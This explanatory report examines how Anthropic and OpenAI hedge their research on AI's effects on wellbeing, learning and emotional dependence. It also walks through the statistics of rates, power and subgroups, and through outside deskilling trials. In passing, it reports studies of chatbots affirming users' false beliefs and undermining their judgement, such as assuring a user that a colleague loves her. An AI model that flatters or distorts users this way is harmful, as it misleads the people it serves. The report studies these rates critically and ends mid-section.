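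## What do the cautious phrases in these reports tell a reader?

Most cautious phrases, or hedges, in the companies' reports mark something that the researchers could not measure or rule out. For example, "associated with" usually means that nobody assigned people to conditions, so the researchers can't tell what caused what. A hedge is usually neither a veiled admission that the company has found harm nor reassurance that there is none, though readers may take it as either. The companies also leave hedges out of claims that need them, including claims of both harm and benefit.

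### Cause and certainty

One heading in Anthropic's six-month study is "Intentionality of AI use was associated with wellbeing and age". From this, a reader can conclude that people who use AI more deliberately tend to report somewhat higher wellbeing. The researchers surveyed people rather than having them use AI more deliberately, so they can't tell whether that would improve wellbeing. "Linked to", "tied to" and "correlated with" make the same limited claim.

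Anthropic's survey could not have shown that careless use makes people unhappy, so the softer verb isn't hiding that finding. The association is still some evidence of an effect, because we would expect to see an association if there were one. Much of the early evidence that smoking causes lung cancer also consisted of associations.

Hedges about cause are most useful when they are tied to specific findings. In its announcement of the two studies with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI warned that "not all findings demonstrate clear cause-and-effect" without listing the ones that don't. It was more specific when it reported that people who saw ChatGPT as a friend were more likely to experience negative effects, adding that the study's design could not establish causation for such personal factors.

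"May" limits how certain a claim is. In its announcement of the Trio trial, Anthropic wrote that gains in productivity "may come at the cost of" the skills people need to check code written by AI. Here "may" shows that the claim goes beyond the trial, which covered a single short session, to whole companies over several years. A reader can conclude that Anthropic considers the harm plausible and has not tested it. The word doesn't indicate how likely the harm is, since people use it for things they think are 5% likely as well as 90% likely.

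Anthropic stated the trial's main result without a "may", writing that AI assistance "led to a statistically significant decrease in mastery". Random assignment justifies "led to" for the people in the trial. This "may" does not weaken that result, nor does it suggest that Anthropic has unpublished evidence of engineers losing their skills.

Sometimes "may" is too weak. OpenAI wrote that its classifiers are imperfect and "may miss important nuances". Any classifier that labels millions of conversations will miss some, so it would be more useful to know how many.

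### Measurement, scope and size

"Potential" is the main hedge in Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, because transcripts seldom show what users did next. If Claude assures a woman that her colleague is in love with her, the conversation has the potential for harm whether she laughs it off or writes him a love letter. "Potential" therefore means that harm could have followed, and leaves open whether it did.

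Limits on scope describe who or what the researchers studied. In its report on emotional conversations, Anthropic wrote that "these findings reflect adult usage patterns", because Claude.ai is only open to adults. OpenAI cautioned that its research covered only "English conversations with U.S. participants". These limits don't indicate whether teenagers or people in Brazil fare worse or equally well, so a reader has to look elsewhere for evidence about them.

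Journalists can easily drop the limits on a finding's scope when they write a headline. Iyer (2025), in *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think*, reported Anthropic's finding that emotional support and personal advice made up 2.9% of conversations with Claude. The article gave the figure correctly, but the headline applied a result about Claude to AI in general. Anthropic's figures don't include apps built for companionship.

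OpenAI made a similar generalisation in a single sentence. Most of the "on-platform conversations we assessed" contained no signs of empathy, affection or support, and from this OpenAI concluded that "engaging emotionally is a rare use case for ChatGPT". The main analysis covered only voice mode users, and on the same page OpenAI advised against generalising the results.

"Rare", "small" and "slightly" express the writer's judgement of a number, whereas "associated with" reflects a weakness in the study's design. To assess that judgement, a reader needs the number and what the company counted. A problem that is rare among conversations can be less rare among users, since one person may have many conversations. "Rare" may be accurate rather than an attempt to play down harm, but how reassuring it is depends on how bad each case is, since one in a thousand is a good rate for spelling mistakes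 and a terrible one for plane crashes.

### "No evidence that"

Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall in their capability ratings. In general, a company may have no evidence of an effect because it looked carefully and the effect is absent or tiny, or because it studied too few people, used a poor measure, or never looked. Readers need to know which, but they can't tell from the phrase "no evidence" alone.

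To investigate the fall in capability, Anthropic compared people's usage data with their ratings in March and September. A reader may conclude that it did not detect a simple pattern in which people who used Claude more felt less capable. But according to 虎嗅网, Anthropic pointed out that people may have very different experiences when they use AI more, and that the overall results may hide these differences. This does not make Anthropic's statement a coded admission that Claude was responsible.

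The companies sometimes say there was no effect when they only failed to detect one. OpenAI wrote that a more engaging voice "did not lead to more negative outcomes" than a neutral voice or text. "We did not detect more negative outcomes" would have been more accurate.

Anthropic handled a similar result better in its announcement of the Trio trial. It wrote that people with AI were slightly faster, but that the difference "didn't reach the threshold of statistical significance". The reader learns which way the difference went and that the data were too weak to confirm it.

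### One sentence, taken apart

Anthropic's one-sentence summary of its disempowerment study contains several hedges. In 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic found "the potential for severe disempowerment" only "very rarely", at a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 "depending on the domain".

- The dataset covers one week on Anthropic's consumer service, so the sentence is not about ChatGPT or about Claude Code.
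- "Potential" means that a classifier judged the conversation without knowing what it did to the person.
- "Severe" is the highest of four ratings, so the range leaves out mild and moderate cases.
- "Very rarely" is Anthropic's description of the range that follows it, and a reader can do without it.
- The domains are beliefs, value judgements and actions, which have different rates.

Without the adverb, the sentence means roughly that, in one week of Claude.ai conversations, a classifier judged that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 could have seriously compromised the user's judgement in one of these areas. How many actually did is unknown. It would be misleading to report this as an admission by Anthropic that Claude ruins people's judgement. It would also be misleading to conclude that Claude hardly ever harms anyone, because the study was not designed to count everyone who came to harm.

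Anthropic is less careful in its next sentence, where it warns that "even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people". The warning is sensible, but the rate is for conversations with the potential to affect someone, and Anthropic treats everyone who had such a conversation as affected.

Anthropic's own wording may have contributed to any overstatement of this study in the press. The one-line description of its web page, the kind of text that search engines display, dropped the hedge and said the analysis finds "how often AI undermines users' autonomous judgment". The news site The Decoder used similar wording, telling readers that AI interactions "undermine users' decision-making ability". Its headline added that the study showed "how users develop emotional dependency on Claude", although Anthropic had not followed anyone over time.

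RTTNews' *Daily Use Of AI May Raise Emotional And Psychological Concerns, Study Finds* reported that daily AI use "may be linked to" a higher risk of depressive symptoms and attributed this to a review of nearly 1.5 million Claude conversations. That review was Anthropic's study, which did not measure depression. RTTNews probably merged it with a Harvard-led study from the same month, which, according to Faisal, found that moderate depression was more common among daily AI users. Readers cannot tell from the two hedges, "may" and "linked to", that the finding came from different research.

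### The Trio trial in its abstract, announcement and limitations

Companies usually describe the same study several times, with different amounts of caution. In the abstract of their paper on the Trio trial, Shen and Tamkin wrote that "AI use impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". The trial was randomised, so the causal verb is fair. But the quiz measured how much participants had just learned about a library that was new to them, while "impairs" suggests that they lost abilities they already had, which would be deskilling. The findings about the three abilities also come from a breakdown by question type that the researchers had not preregistered.

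The abstract also states that AI did not deliver "significant efficiency gains on average". In statistics, this means that the time difference was too uncertain to confirm, but many readers will take "significant" in its everyday sense and think that AI saved hardly any time.

At the top of its announcement, Anthropic referred to "mastery" of what the participants had just used, which is closer to what the quiz tested. "Decrease" is still misleading, because one group ended up with less mastery than the other, but nobody's mastery went down. Anthropic also wrote that the AI group scored "17% lower". The averages were 50% and 67%, so the gap was 17 percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. The "17%" is probably a slip, and it makes the harm look smaller, although Anthropic gave both averages further down.

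The announcement is least consistent about whether the way people used the assistant affected their learning. Near the beginning, Anthropic wrote that how someone used AI "influenced how much information they retained". Much later, it wrote that its analysis "does not draw a causal link between interaction patterns and learning outcomes". The second statement is right, because participants chose how to use the assistant. A manager who reads only the opening could reasonably conclude that training staff to ask better questions would solve the problem.

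Anthropic discussed the trial's limitations near the end of its report, calling the sample relatively small and noting that the quiz came shortly after the task. It also listed questions for future research, including whether the effect fades as engineers become more fluent and whether help from AI differs from help from a person. The last question is important because the developers might have learned just as little if a helpful colleague had written the code, and the result would then be about getting help rather than about AI.

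Despite these limitations, a reader of all three descriptions can conclude that access to this assistant reduced what these developers learned in one short session. Nobody tested whether AI makes programmers worse at debugging, but someone who reads only the abstract may think it does.

### How the press reworded the December study

Three news outlets described the six-month study of wellbeing very differently.

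| Source | How people use AI and their wellbeing | Amount of Claude use and the fall in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People's approach to AI "tended to be more closely linked to wellbeing" than their amount of use | No evidence that changes in use explained the fall |
| Europa Press | The way people use AI "influences" wellbeing more than the time they spend on it | Does not mention the fall |
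| 凤凰网 | Deliberate use is the key to why experienced users get stronger and young people weaker | No causal relationship at all, so AI should not take the blame |
| 虎嗅网 | Deliberate use is more clearly associated with wellbeing than the amount of use | Anthropic found no evidence that changes in use explained the fall |

Europa Press, a Spanish news agency, used a causal verb in its headline and repeated the idea in the first sentence. It correctly reported further down that the study does not support any causal claim, but people who saw only the headline got the wrong version.

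Anthropic may be partly responsible for the verb. Europa Press quoted the company's conclusion that people mainly use AI as a tool for doing tasks, so it "directly influences" what they feel able to do. The quotation is in Spanish, and the translator may have strengthened it. If the translation is accurate, Anthropic's conclusion includes a causal claim that the company's own caveats rule out.

The article on 凤凰网 (iFeng) makes two opposite mistakes. It first says AI should not take the blame for the fall in capability, as if a lack of evidence showed that AI wasn't the cause. Later it warns that people depend on AI like someone who can no longer walk without a crutch, and that this dependence is secretly devouring their real lives. Anthropic's survey supports neither claim. The article explains only near the end, after several statements about what caused what, that the study was observational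 and that nobody knows whether heavy use damages relationships or people with poor relationships use AI more.

虎嗅网 (Huxiu) kept the limits next to the findings they apply to. Right after describing the fall in capability, it explained that Anthropic could not determine whether AI was the cause, because it had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude and did not test anyone's skills. Huxiu also mentioned that the groups of heaviest users were small. 凤凰网 wrote instead that the top 1% of users were still in excellent mental shape.

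Small changes in wording can matter too. Anthropic found no evidence that rising Claude use explained the decline. Faisal wrote that, according to Anthropic, it "did not explain the decline", despite including a whole section on what the study can't prove.

Coverage of the OpenAI and Media Lab trial varied just as widely. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT* lists seven headlines. Engadget wrote that the studies "found links between loneliness and ChatGPT use", which is accurate. Vice wrote that people who use ChatGPT too much "Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It", and Gizmodo wrote that lonely people "Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots". But the trial could not show that heavy use caused dependence, and participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start.

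Business Insider's headline "The hidden cost of brainstorming with ChatGPT" seems to come from OpenAI's claim that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence", a claim that the revised paper does not support.

### What happens to caveats after publication

Research on health news suggests that exaggeration often begins before journalists are involved. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. A third of the releases made stronger causal claims than the papers did. When a release exaggerated, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The comparison is observational, and some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists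 to exaggerate. But the pattern is consistent with The Decoder's wording, which resembled Anthropic's description of its own study.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) found no clear evidence that caveats reduce news coverage. The randomised trial took 312 press releases from nine press offices and assigned some to receive an explicit statement about whether the research could show cause. About 53% of these got coverage, compared with 56% of the others.

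But the caveats often disappeared. Press officers did not always accept the suggested changes, and even when a release included a caveat, only about 20% of the news stories did. A company that hedges its findings properly can still expect many stories to leave the hedge out.

Readers may also not understand hedges as researchers intend them. In *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge how strongly different headlines implied a cause. People saw "makes" as stronger than "can make", but did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "associated with". Researchers use "might cause" to suggest a possible cause, and "associated with" to make no claim about cause. If most readers read both as the same mild warning, choosing carefully between them achieves little. A full sentence, such as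 "we can't tell whether AI use affected wellbeing or the reverse", probably works better.

Admitting uncertainty need not reduce trust much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a numerical range around a figure trusted it only slightly less, if at all. Vaguer verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. This is a reason for companies to publish ranges and error rates instead of relying on "may". But the experiments used facts such as unemployment and migration figures, and people may react differently when a company describes the effects of its own product.

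### Does a company hedge good news as heavily as bad?

A company is cautious in a one-sided way if it overstates benefits and understates harms relative to its evidence. A reader can test for this by comparing the strength of each claim with the evidence behind it. Counting hedges is not enough, because a randomised trial justifies stronger language than a survey.

| Source | Benefit or reassurance | Harm |
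|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announcement of the Trio trial | "AI can speed up some tasks by 80%" | AI "led to a statistically significant decrease in mastery" |
| Anthropic, six-month study | Feeling that AI extends one's abilities was associated with higher wellbeing | Feeling resigned to AI was associated with lower wellbeing |
| Anthropic, interviews with 80,508 users | AI is "already helping people" | AI is "also costing people" |
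| OpenAI, voice mode | "associated with better well-being when used briefly" | "worse outcomes with prolonged daily use" |
| OpenAI, four-week trial | The engaging voice "did not lead to more negative outcomes" | Non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence" |

The middle three pairs treat good and bad results alike. In the six-month study, Anthropic used the same verb for both. It also cautioned that its results do not necessarily mean AI makes people's skills better or worse, according to Europa Press. It offered a less flattering explanation for one favourable result, which is that people who already feel capable may be better at benefiting from AI. In the last pair, OpenAI overstated both the reassuring result and the harmful one.

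The caution in the first pair is less even. The 80% figure comes from an earlier Anthropic study in which Claude estimated, from transcripts, how long tasks would have taken without AI. The study could not account for time people spent checking or correcting the work afterwards. Anthropic wrote "can" and "some tasks", and it described the research as observational, but it mentioned the 80% twice without saying that Claude had estimated it. It called the results of the Trio trial "preliminary" and discussed their limits at length, even though random assignment made them stronger evidence of cause. Within the trial, it treated the two sides equally, reporting that the small time saving was not significant.

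Anthropic's summary of the disempowerment study is also uneven. Anthropic hedged the harm with "potential" throughout most of the text, but stated that AI's influence is helpful "in the vast majority of cases". That is a claim about frequency and needs a count, but Anthropic had not measured it. OpenAI introduced its research by saying that AI tools "can enhance daily life" and gave no evidence, but few people would dispute such a modest claim.

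Both companies also used "importantly" to draw attention to a reassuring result. OpenAI used it for the finding about the engaging voice, and Anthropic used it in writing that AI assistance "didn't guarantee a lower score". Anthropic's statement is true, but it would be true of almost any harm that shows up in averages, since some people in the worse-off group usually do well.

In these passages, the companies hedged good and bad results about equally. The imbalance is mostly in the surrounding sentences, which many readers see first and where the companies describe benefits in general or emphasise good news. But some of the unhedged claims were about harm, such as Anthropic's line that AI "undermines" judgement and OpenAI's claim about emotional dependence, so the companies don't always err in their own favour.

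These passages are a small selection, and other pairs could give a different result. Independent raters could provide a firmer answer by scoring every claim in the companies' reports against the study design behind it, without knowing which company made the claim.

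## What can a low rate, a small change or a null result hide?

A low rate can still mean a million people, and a small average change can hide a much larger one among young people. A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Alarming figures can also mislead, for example when most of the cases a classifier flags are mistakes. The calculations below are this report's own, not the companies'. They use published figures where these exist and invented numbers where they don't.

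### From a percentage to a number of people

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people

eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* referred to "potentially millions" of users, which is a little generous for a single week. It also reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people.

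The 1.2 million are people whose conversations appeared to show attachment. How many really are attached depends on the two error rates missing from OpenAI's announcement:

true share = (flagged share − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share detected − share wrongly flagged)

With a flagged share of 0.15%, different invented error rates give very different answers.

| Attached users detected | Other users wrongly flagged | Users who are really attached |
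|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.2 million |
| 50% | None | 2.4 million |
| 100% | 0.1% | 400,000 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 800,000 |
| Any share | 0.15% | None |

In the third row, the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary user in a thousand, yet about 800,000 of its 1.2 million flags are false. If the same classifier flagged 15% of users for some common behaviour, false alarms would make up less than 1% of the flags. By contrast, missing half of the real cases halves the count, whether the behaviour is rare or common.

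A bigger sample doesn't correct a classifier's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of Claude conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because they sampled 1.5 million conversations, but it only accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled. If the classifier made mistakes, the true rate could lie well outside it.

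A company can have clinicians read a few hundred flagged conversations to find out how many flags are false. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the table's fourth row, 400,000 attached users remain among nearly 799 million unflagged users, so the clinicians would have to check about 2,000 unflagged users to find one missed case.

### From conversations to people

Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Suppose someone has 500 conversations with Claude, or about ten a week for a year. If every conversation carried the same risk, independently of the others, their chance of at least one severe case would be:

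1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^500 ≈ 1 − 0.68 = 0.32

The assumption behind this alarming 32% chance is almost certainly wrong. Someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them today will probably bring it up again tomorrow. In most of the groups of conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined for distorted beliefs, the problem escalated as the conversation went on. A programmer who only asks Claude to fix bugs might have 5,000 conversations without a severe case.

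If 1,300 people had 500 conversations each, 500 of the 650,000 conversations would be severe at Anthropic's rate. Those 500 could come from as many as 500 people or as few as one.

| How the 500 severe conversations are spread | People with at least one |
|---|---|
| Independently, as in the calculation | About 415 (32%) |
| Ten each among 50 people | 50 (4%) |
| A hundred each among five people | 5 (0.4%) |

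Clustering therefore means that fewer people are affected. But each of the five people in the last row has a severe conversation every three or four days, and is probably in much more trouble than someone who has one in a year.

Counts per account would settle this. Anthropic could label each account's conversations for several months, then publish how many accounts had no severe cases, one, or many. Sharma and colleagues wrote that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, but Anthropic could store a running count for each account without keeping the text, and publish only the totals.

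For now, the rate can be scaled up to conversations but not to people. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Many of those conversations could involve the same people, so it would be wrong to report 76,000 new victims a day. The calculation also depends on the chatbot and its users behaving like Claude and Claude's users.

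### Percentage points and per cent

There are two ordinary ways to describe the gap between the Trio trial's quiz averages, 67% without AI and 50% with it:

67 − 50 = 17 percentage points

17 ÷ 67 ≈ 25%

A score "17% lower" than 67%, as Anthropic's announcement put it, would be about 56%.

Shen and Tamkin also wrote "17%" in their paper, but this doesn't match another figure they reported. They gave the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is 15.4% of the available points, whereas 17 percentage points would be about 4.6 points. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because the AI group scored roughly a quarter lower either way.

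Counting the marks people lost can make the same result sound more dramatic. The group without AI lost 33% of the marks and the AI group lost 50%, or about one and a half times as many. This is just as accurate as reporting a gap of 17 percentage points.

Relative figures are hard to interpret without the starting rate. OpenAI announced that it had reduced ChatGPT's undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. An 80% cut would prevent 8 undesired replies in every 100 if the starting rate was 10 in 100, but only 8 in every 10,000 if it was 10 in 10,000. The starting rate matters for claims about harm too. Faisal reported a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to experience moderate depression. If 10% of other people had it, 13% of daily users would, a difference of three percentage points.

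### A large effect in a small trial

The Trio trial's effect size was d = 0.738, with 26 people in each group. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate would vary from one trial to another, is approximately:

√(1/26 + 1/26 + 0.738² ÷ (2 × 52)) ≈ 0.29

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.738 ± 1.96 × 0.29 ≈ 0.2 to 1.3

The effect of 0.738 corresponds to 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, so the interval runs from about 1 point to about 7. A manager might reasonably ignore a 1-point difference, but if the difference were 7 points, the average person without AI would outscore about 90% of the AI group. The trial is good evidence that access to the assistant lowered scores, but it leaves the size of the drop very uncertain.

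The true effect is also more likely to be below 0.738 than the interval alone suggests, because small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects. With 26 people per group, a difference has to be at least about d = 0.56 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.4, a trial of this size could reach significance only by overestimating it.

This would happen in about three trials out of ten, and the estimates in those three would average a little over 0.7. If journals and journalists ignored the other seven, readers would think the effect was nearly twice its real size. The Trio result is close to that average, but a true effect of 0.7 would often produce the same result, so it doesn't show that the true effect is 0.4.

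The overestimate comes from selecting significant results, so it would disappear if researchers published every trial and readers averaged them all. Preregistration helps because it makes unpublished trials easier to notice. Pilot studies are usually smaller than main trials, so their estimates are less precise. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot found a d of 1.7, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.7, so the much smaller effect in the main trial was compatible with the pilot result.

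### When a study finds nothing

A study's statistical power is its chance of getting a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing the effect one time in five. The smallest correlation a study can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 ÷ √(number of people − 3).

Anthropic surveyed 624 people twice:

2.8 ÷ √621 ≈ 0.11

According to 虎嗅网, changes in how much these people used Claude mostly had no clear association with changes in their wellbeing. A study this size would miss a true correlation of 0.11 about one time in five, and one of 0.05 about three times in four. A correlation of 0.11 is roughly a Cohen's d of 0.22 between two groups of equal size, which is small by the usual convention. Anthropic's result is therefore reasonable evidence against a strong, simple link between using Claude more and feeling worse, but the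 study could easily have missed a weak one.

Zhao and colleagues had almost the same number of people, 625, in their experiment on giving up AI assistants, and only just detected a drop in loneliness (p = 0.03). If their estimate is exactly right, an identical experiment would find a significant drop only about 58% of the time, so a repeat that didn't find one would be weak evidence that they were wrong.

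When a study compares two groups, the smallest d it can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 × √(1/size of group A + 1/size of group B).

| Comparison that found no significant difference | Approximate group sizes | Smallest d detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One ChatGPT voice against text, four-week trial | 327 and 327 | 0.22 |
| Heaviest 5% of Claude users against the rest | 110 and 2,080 | 0.27 |
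| Heaviest 1% of Claude users against the rest | 22 and 2,170 | 0.60 |
| Time taken with and without AI, Trio trial | 26 and 26 | 0.78 |

These figures are rough. The four-week trial could probably detect effects somewhat smaller than 0.22 on loneliness and socialising, because its researchers could take people's starting scores into account. For the heaviest 1% of Claude users, Anthropic could easily have missed a medium-sized difference in wellbeing.

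The last row concerns a possible benefit. The AI group in the Trio trial finished about two minutes sooner, and the p-value of 0.391 implies a 95% interval from roughly three minutes slower to seven minutes faster. Saving seven minutes would be useful on tasks with a 35-minute limit. Citing this trial as proof that AI doesn't save programmers time is the same mistake as citing Anthropic's survey as proof that heavy use is safe.

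### Noise and opposite effects

The imprecision of Anthropic's questionnaire is an especially serious problem when measuring change over time. Subtracting someone's March score from their September score removes much of what is stable about them but keeps the random error in both scores.

The wellbeing measures had reliabilities (Cronbach's alpha) of around 0.65. Suppose that people's March and September scores had a correlation of 0.5. The reliability of the change would then be:

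(0.65 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.30

To get the correlation that researchers would observe, multiply the true one by the square root of this reliability. If changes in Claude use and changes in capability had a true correlation of 0.20, and Anthropic measured use perfectly, it would observe:

0.20 × √0.30 ≈ 0.11

So Anthropic could have missed a correlation nearly twice as large as the earlier calculation suggests. It could detect smaller correlations by asking more questions about each aspect of wellbeing or by surveying more people.

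A null result can hide opposite effects on different users. Suppose half of Claude's users ask it to explain things and feel more capable the more they use it, while the other half hand over their work and feel less capable by the same amount. The overall correlation between use and feeling capable would be zero, even if Anthropic surveyed a million people. To find the two effects, Anthropic would have to group users by how they use Claude and analyse each group separately.

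### An average fall and the age groups inside it

Capability ratings fell by 0.09 on average, but by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. 凤凰网 reported the direction of change for the other age groups but not its size. The example below uses invented sizes that fit those directions, and an invented share of the sample for each age group.

| Age | Share of the sample | Average change | Contribution to the overall change |
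|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 15% | −0.27 | −0.0405 |
| 25–34 | 35% | −0.15 | −0.0525 |
| 35–54 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 55 and over | 15% | +0.02 | +0.003 |
| Everyone | 100% | | −0.09 |

In this example, half the sample accounts for the entire fall, and the average does not describe the middle age group.

Results for subgroups are less reliable than results for the whole sample, so the result for the youngest group is not a reason to dismiss the average. In the example, the youngest group is 15% of 624 people, or 94. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% interval for the group's average fall would be about 0.13 to 0.41, compared with about 0.04 to 0.14 for the whole sample.

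Splitting a sample also creates more chances for a false alarm. With four age groups, Anthropic's four measures of wellbeing make 16 comparisons. If nothing had really changed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from about 19% to:

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%

Readers hear about the group with the largest change, so its estimate is likely too high, for the same reason that estimates from small trials with significant results are. Even if the pattern across ages is real, the true fall among young people could be well below 0.27.

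To show that two groups changed by different amounts, researchers have to test the difference between them directly, as Anthropic did when it compared men and women who used Claude for emotional support. A common mistake is to conclude that the groups differ because the change was significant in one and not in the other. Suppose a fall of 0.15 is significant among 218 people aged 25 to 34 but not among 60 older people. Both groups changed by the same amount, and only their sizes differ.

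The most convincing check would be to announce a single main test, whether capability falls more among people aged 18 to 24 than among everyone else, and then repeat the survey with a new sample.

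## Do outside researchers find the same, and what can they check?

Outside experiments support Anthropic's finding that people do worse on their own just after working with an AI assistant. Another suggests that giving up AI for two weeks makes people slightly less lonely, an effect the companies' studies were not designed to test. In the few cases where companies and outsiders have run similar studies, the companies' results are no milder. Outsiders can repeat a company's experiment, but they can check very little of what it publishes about conversations, because the company holds the data.

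### Fractions and reading without the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans. In the first trial, people worked through 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the correct answer at once.

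The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up. The second trial repeated the first with new people and a better design. The third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each session took about 15 minutes.

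| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Effect size (d) | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three trials. They also skipped more, but in the second and largest trial this difference was not significant (p = 0.239). The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

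The first trial probably overestimates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test only if they had the AI. The group without AI lost 26% of its people and the AI group lost 3%, so the group without AI ended up with fewer people who were bad at fractions. Liu and colleagues pointed this out. In the second trial, they tested everyone on easy fractions before anyone had the AI, and the effect was less than half as large.

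The trials are better evidence of impaired skill formation than of deskilling, because people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Those who did eleven problems by hand got more practice than those who read the AI's answers. Effort may also have played a part. Liu and colleagues suggest that working something out feels slow after a run of instant answers. They tested people straight after removing the AI, so the difference might have disappeared by the next day.

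The second trial also shows why it is risky to compare people by how they used the assistant. In the AI group, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and those participants later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Similarly, in the Trio trial, developers who asked for explanations scored about as well as those without AI.

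But 37 people said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89%. Ignoring an assistant can hardly teach someone more about fractions than not having one. These people were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, though the easy test at the start did not show it. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been weaker or less interested from the start.

Anthropic's own trial found greater harm on this outcome (d = 0.738) than any of these three outside studies. But its estimate is very uncertain, and learning a new programming library is different from practising fractions.

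Liu and colleagues also cite two earlier trials of learning. In one, high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse once they had to work without it, though a version designed as a tutor caused less harm. In the other, university students who had used AI for coursework did worse later.

### Doctors who had used AI

None of the companies' studies tested whether people had lost a skill they already had. The best-known test of this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, in which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

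After the clinics introduced the AI software, they switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI and compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

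The study is observational, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI. Other things may also have changed that winter. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the clinics started using AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI.

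Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But they could not adjust for some other factors, such as how long the doctors spent looking, which they had no record of. A doctor with more patients to see may look more quickly.

On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before they began using it. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight points. The doctors' own searching may have declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

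A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find deskilling. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise was not significant after adjustment.

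The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either, since every doctor went through the three stages in the same order. The inexperienced doctors were also getting more practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so they don't rule out a drop almost as large as the one in Poland.

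*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described results from another colonoscopy study as "a reassuring signal". Together, these studies make deskilling among doctors a possibility worth testing in a randomised trial. They are only weak evidence about chatbots, because colonoscopy software that marks a spot on a screen still leaves the doctor to do most of the work.

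### Two weeks without AI assistants

The 625 participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment on giving up AI normally used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for either one day or fourteen days, and it could also detect ChatGPT messages sent from a phone. The researchers included the one-day group so that every participant would expect to give something up.

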